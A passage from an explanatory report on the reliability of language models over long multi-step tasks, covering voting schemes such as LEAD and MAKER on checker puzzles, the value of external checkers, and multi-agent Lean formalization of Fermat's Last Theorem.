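| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
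| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the 224-move puzzle, never solved the 255-move one and nearly always solved the 288-move one. Success here depends less on length than on whether the puzzle contains a move that the model usually gets wrong.

LEAD first asks the model for the next move as many times as there are checkers of each colour, and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they don't, it asks for the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the previous one. It discards replies from the earlier position that contradict the move already made. It then counts the remaining replies as votes on the undecided move until one answer leads by three.

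A hard move can become easy when the model's reply starts one move earlier. On the board with 15 checkers per colour, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right only half the time when its reply began there. When its reply began one move earlier, its accuracy was 74% on each of the two moves. Apparently, nearly all the replies that got the earlier move right also got the hardest one right, and LEAD discards the replies that got the earlier move wrong. o4-mini's success rate on the 195-move puzzle fell from 76% to zero when every reply started from the current position.

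However, LEAD can't undo a wrong move once it has accepted it, and it never looks ahead if the first replies all give the same wrong answer. Unanimous wrong answers were so common with GPT-5.2 on the largest board that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first votes to 70. A solution then took about 43.5 million tokens, compared with 2.1 million for ordinary voting. LEAD can also be less accurate than ordinary voting, with which Alibaba's Qwen3-235B solved the 14-checker puzzle every time, compared with 84% of the time with LEAD.

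### Checks that don't depend on a vote

A program could easily catch most of the errors in checker jumping. The models usually chose a good move but wrote down the resulting board incorrectly. In a long row of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Counting the checkers would expose either mistake.

MAKER already did something similar for the Tower of Hanoi. Its format check discarded any reply that didn't list each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once, so a reply that lost a disk could never win a vote. Pushkin and Abbé compared LEAD with voting alone, without MAKER's filter for suspect replies, and doubted that such a filter would catch systematic errors. But checking that every board has the right number of red and blue checkers and one empty space would catch the errors they describe, so the lack of a simple check may explain some of the bottleneck.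 Pushkin and Abbé suggest giving each checker its own number, which might prevent the errors, but they haven't tested this.

A reliable checker is much more powerful than a vote because the right answer doesn't have to be the most common one. If the model gets a step right only 1% of the time, it needs 100 tries on average, but it can keep trying until the checker accepts one. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. If the model tries again after every rejection, the odds of ending up with a wrong answer are

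(1 − p)f/p to 1

With 99% step accuracy and a checker that misses 1% of errors, about one step in 9,900 ends up wrong, and the 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to nearly 6,900. This assumes the checker misses errors at random. If it always misses the same kind of error, more tries won't help.

The check also has to test the right thing. A program can easily tell whether a Tower of Hanoi move is legal, but a series of legal moves may never solve the puzzle. Running code can likewise show that a plan fails, as it did for o4-mini's first attempt at the river crossing, but a program that passes a few tests may still fail on other inputs.

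### A proof with 29,511 checked theorems

Proof checkers come closest to a perfect check. In August 2026, dozens of AI agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the proof took 11 days, 13 million lines and about six billion output tokens.

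Anthropic's project timeline, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that the finished proof uses 29,511 theorems. Many of them don't depend on each other, so the longest chain is shorter, but every theorem has to be right. Without any checks, the error rate per theorem would have to be about one in 43,000 to give an even chance of getting them all right.

The agents split each large theorem into smaller statements, proved that the large one followed from them, and then proved the smaller ones in the same way. Lean checked each proof separately, so an agent could build on a theorem without relying on whoever proved it. Anthropic then checked the whole proof again with two independent tools and confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

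Lean can't determine whether a statement is worth proving, or whether an unproved one is true. An agent might waste days on a false statement, so other agents usually reviewed statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false statement because the argument for it seemed sound. Another reviewer calculated a specific case and found a counterexample before anyone started a proof.

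The first attempts failed even though every link was checked, because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps the plan outside their own memory by recording which statements depend on which and showing which are ready to be proved.

The outline of the proof came from mathematicians. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been working on his own Lean proof, identifies it as a version published in 1995. The agents still had to find thousands of intermediate steps themselves, and the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. MAKER had far more help, because its prompt contained the rule for every move.

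Anthropic repeated the proof in November with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first time, and that their proof was one-seventh as long. The agents coordinated through a shared database, without Prove2Me or a researcher to guide them. But they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones toward the theorem, and with 47 lemmas from the first proof, so the newer model alone doesn't account for the time saved.

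These projects show that a system of language models can complete an enormous task when something checks every step. Each project is a single success, so they don't show how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Miranda's proposed comparison would need many proofs of different lengths, including failed attempts.

### Models checking their own work

Without an outside check, a model has to notice its own mistakes, and the evidence on whether it can is mixed. In tests by Panda and colleagues and by Serval, models hardly ever recovered on their own.

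The eight-move replies in *LEAD* measure this more directly. When GPT-5.2 started from its hardest position, it got each of the eight moves right half the time. If it had noticed and repaired the wrong boards, its accuracy would have risen over the later moves. This covers only one position in one puzzle, and the model may have caught other mistakes in its hidden reasoning before it replied. Asking for eight moves instead of one improved accuracy on the hardest moves, so planning ahead seems to help a model avoid some mistakes that it doesn't repair afterwards.

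Starting again may work better than asking for a correction, because Cheng and colleagues found that leaving a wrong solution in the prompt is harmful. MAKER avoids this problem by leaving rejected replies out of the prompt for each new attempt.

The Fermat agents sometimes corrected themselves. On the last day, one agent was checking whether two maps must be equal when it cancelled a third map from the wrong side of an equation, but it noticed the mistake and redid the calculation correctly. That evening, an agent realized it had made much the same mistake in a review only after another agent objected. Claude mostly chose the excerpts these examples come from, so they can't show how often such mistakes go unnoticed.
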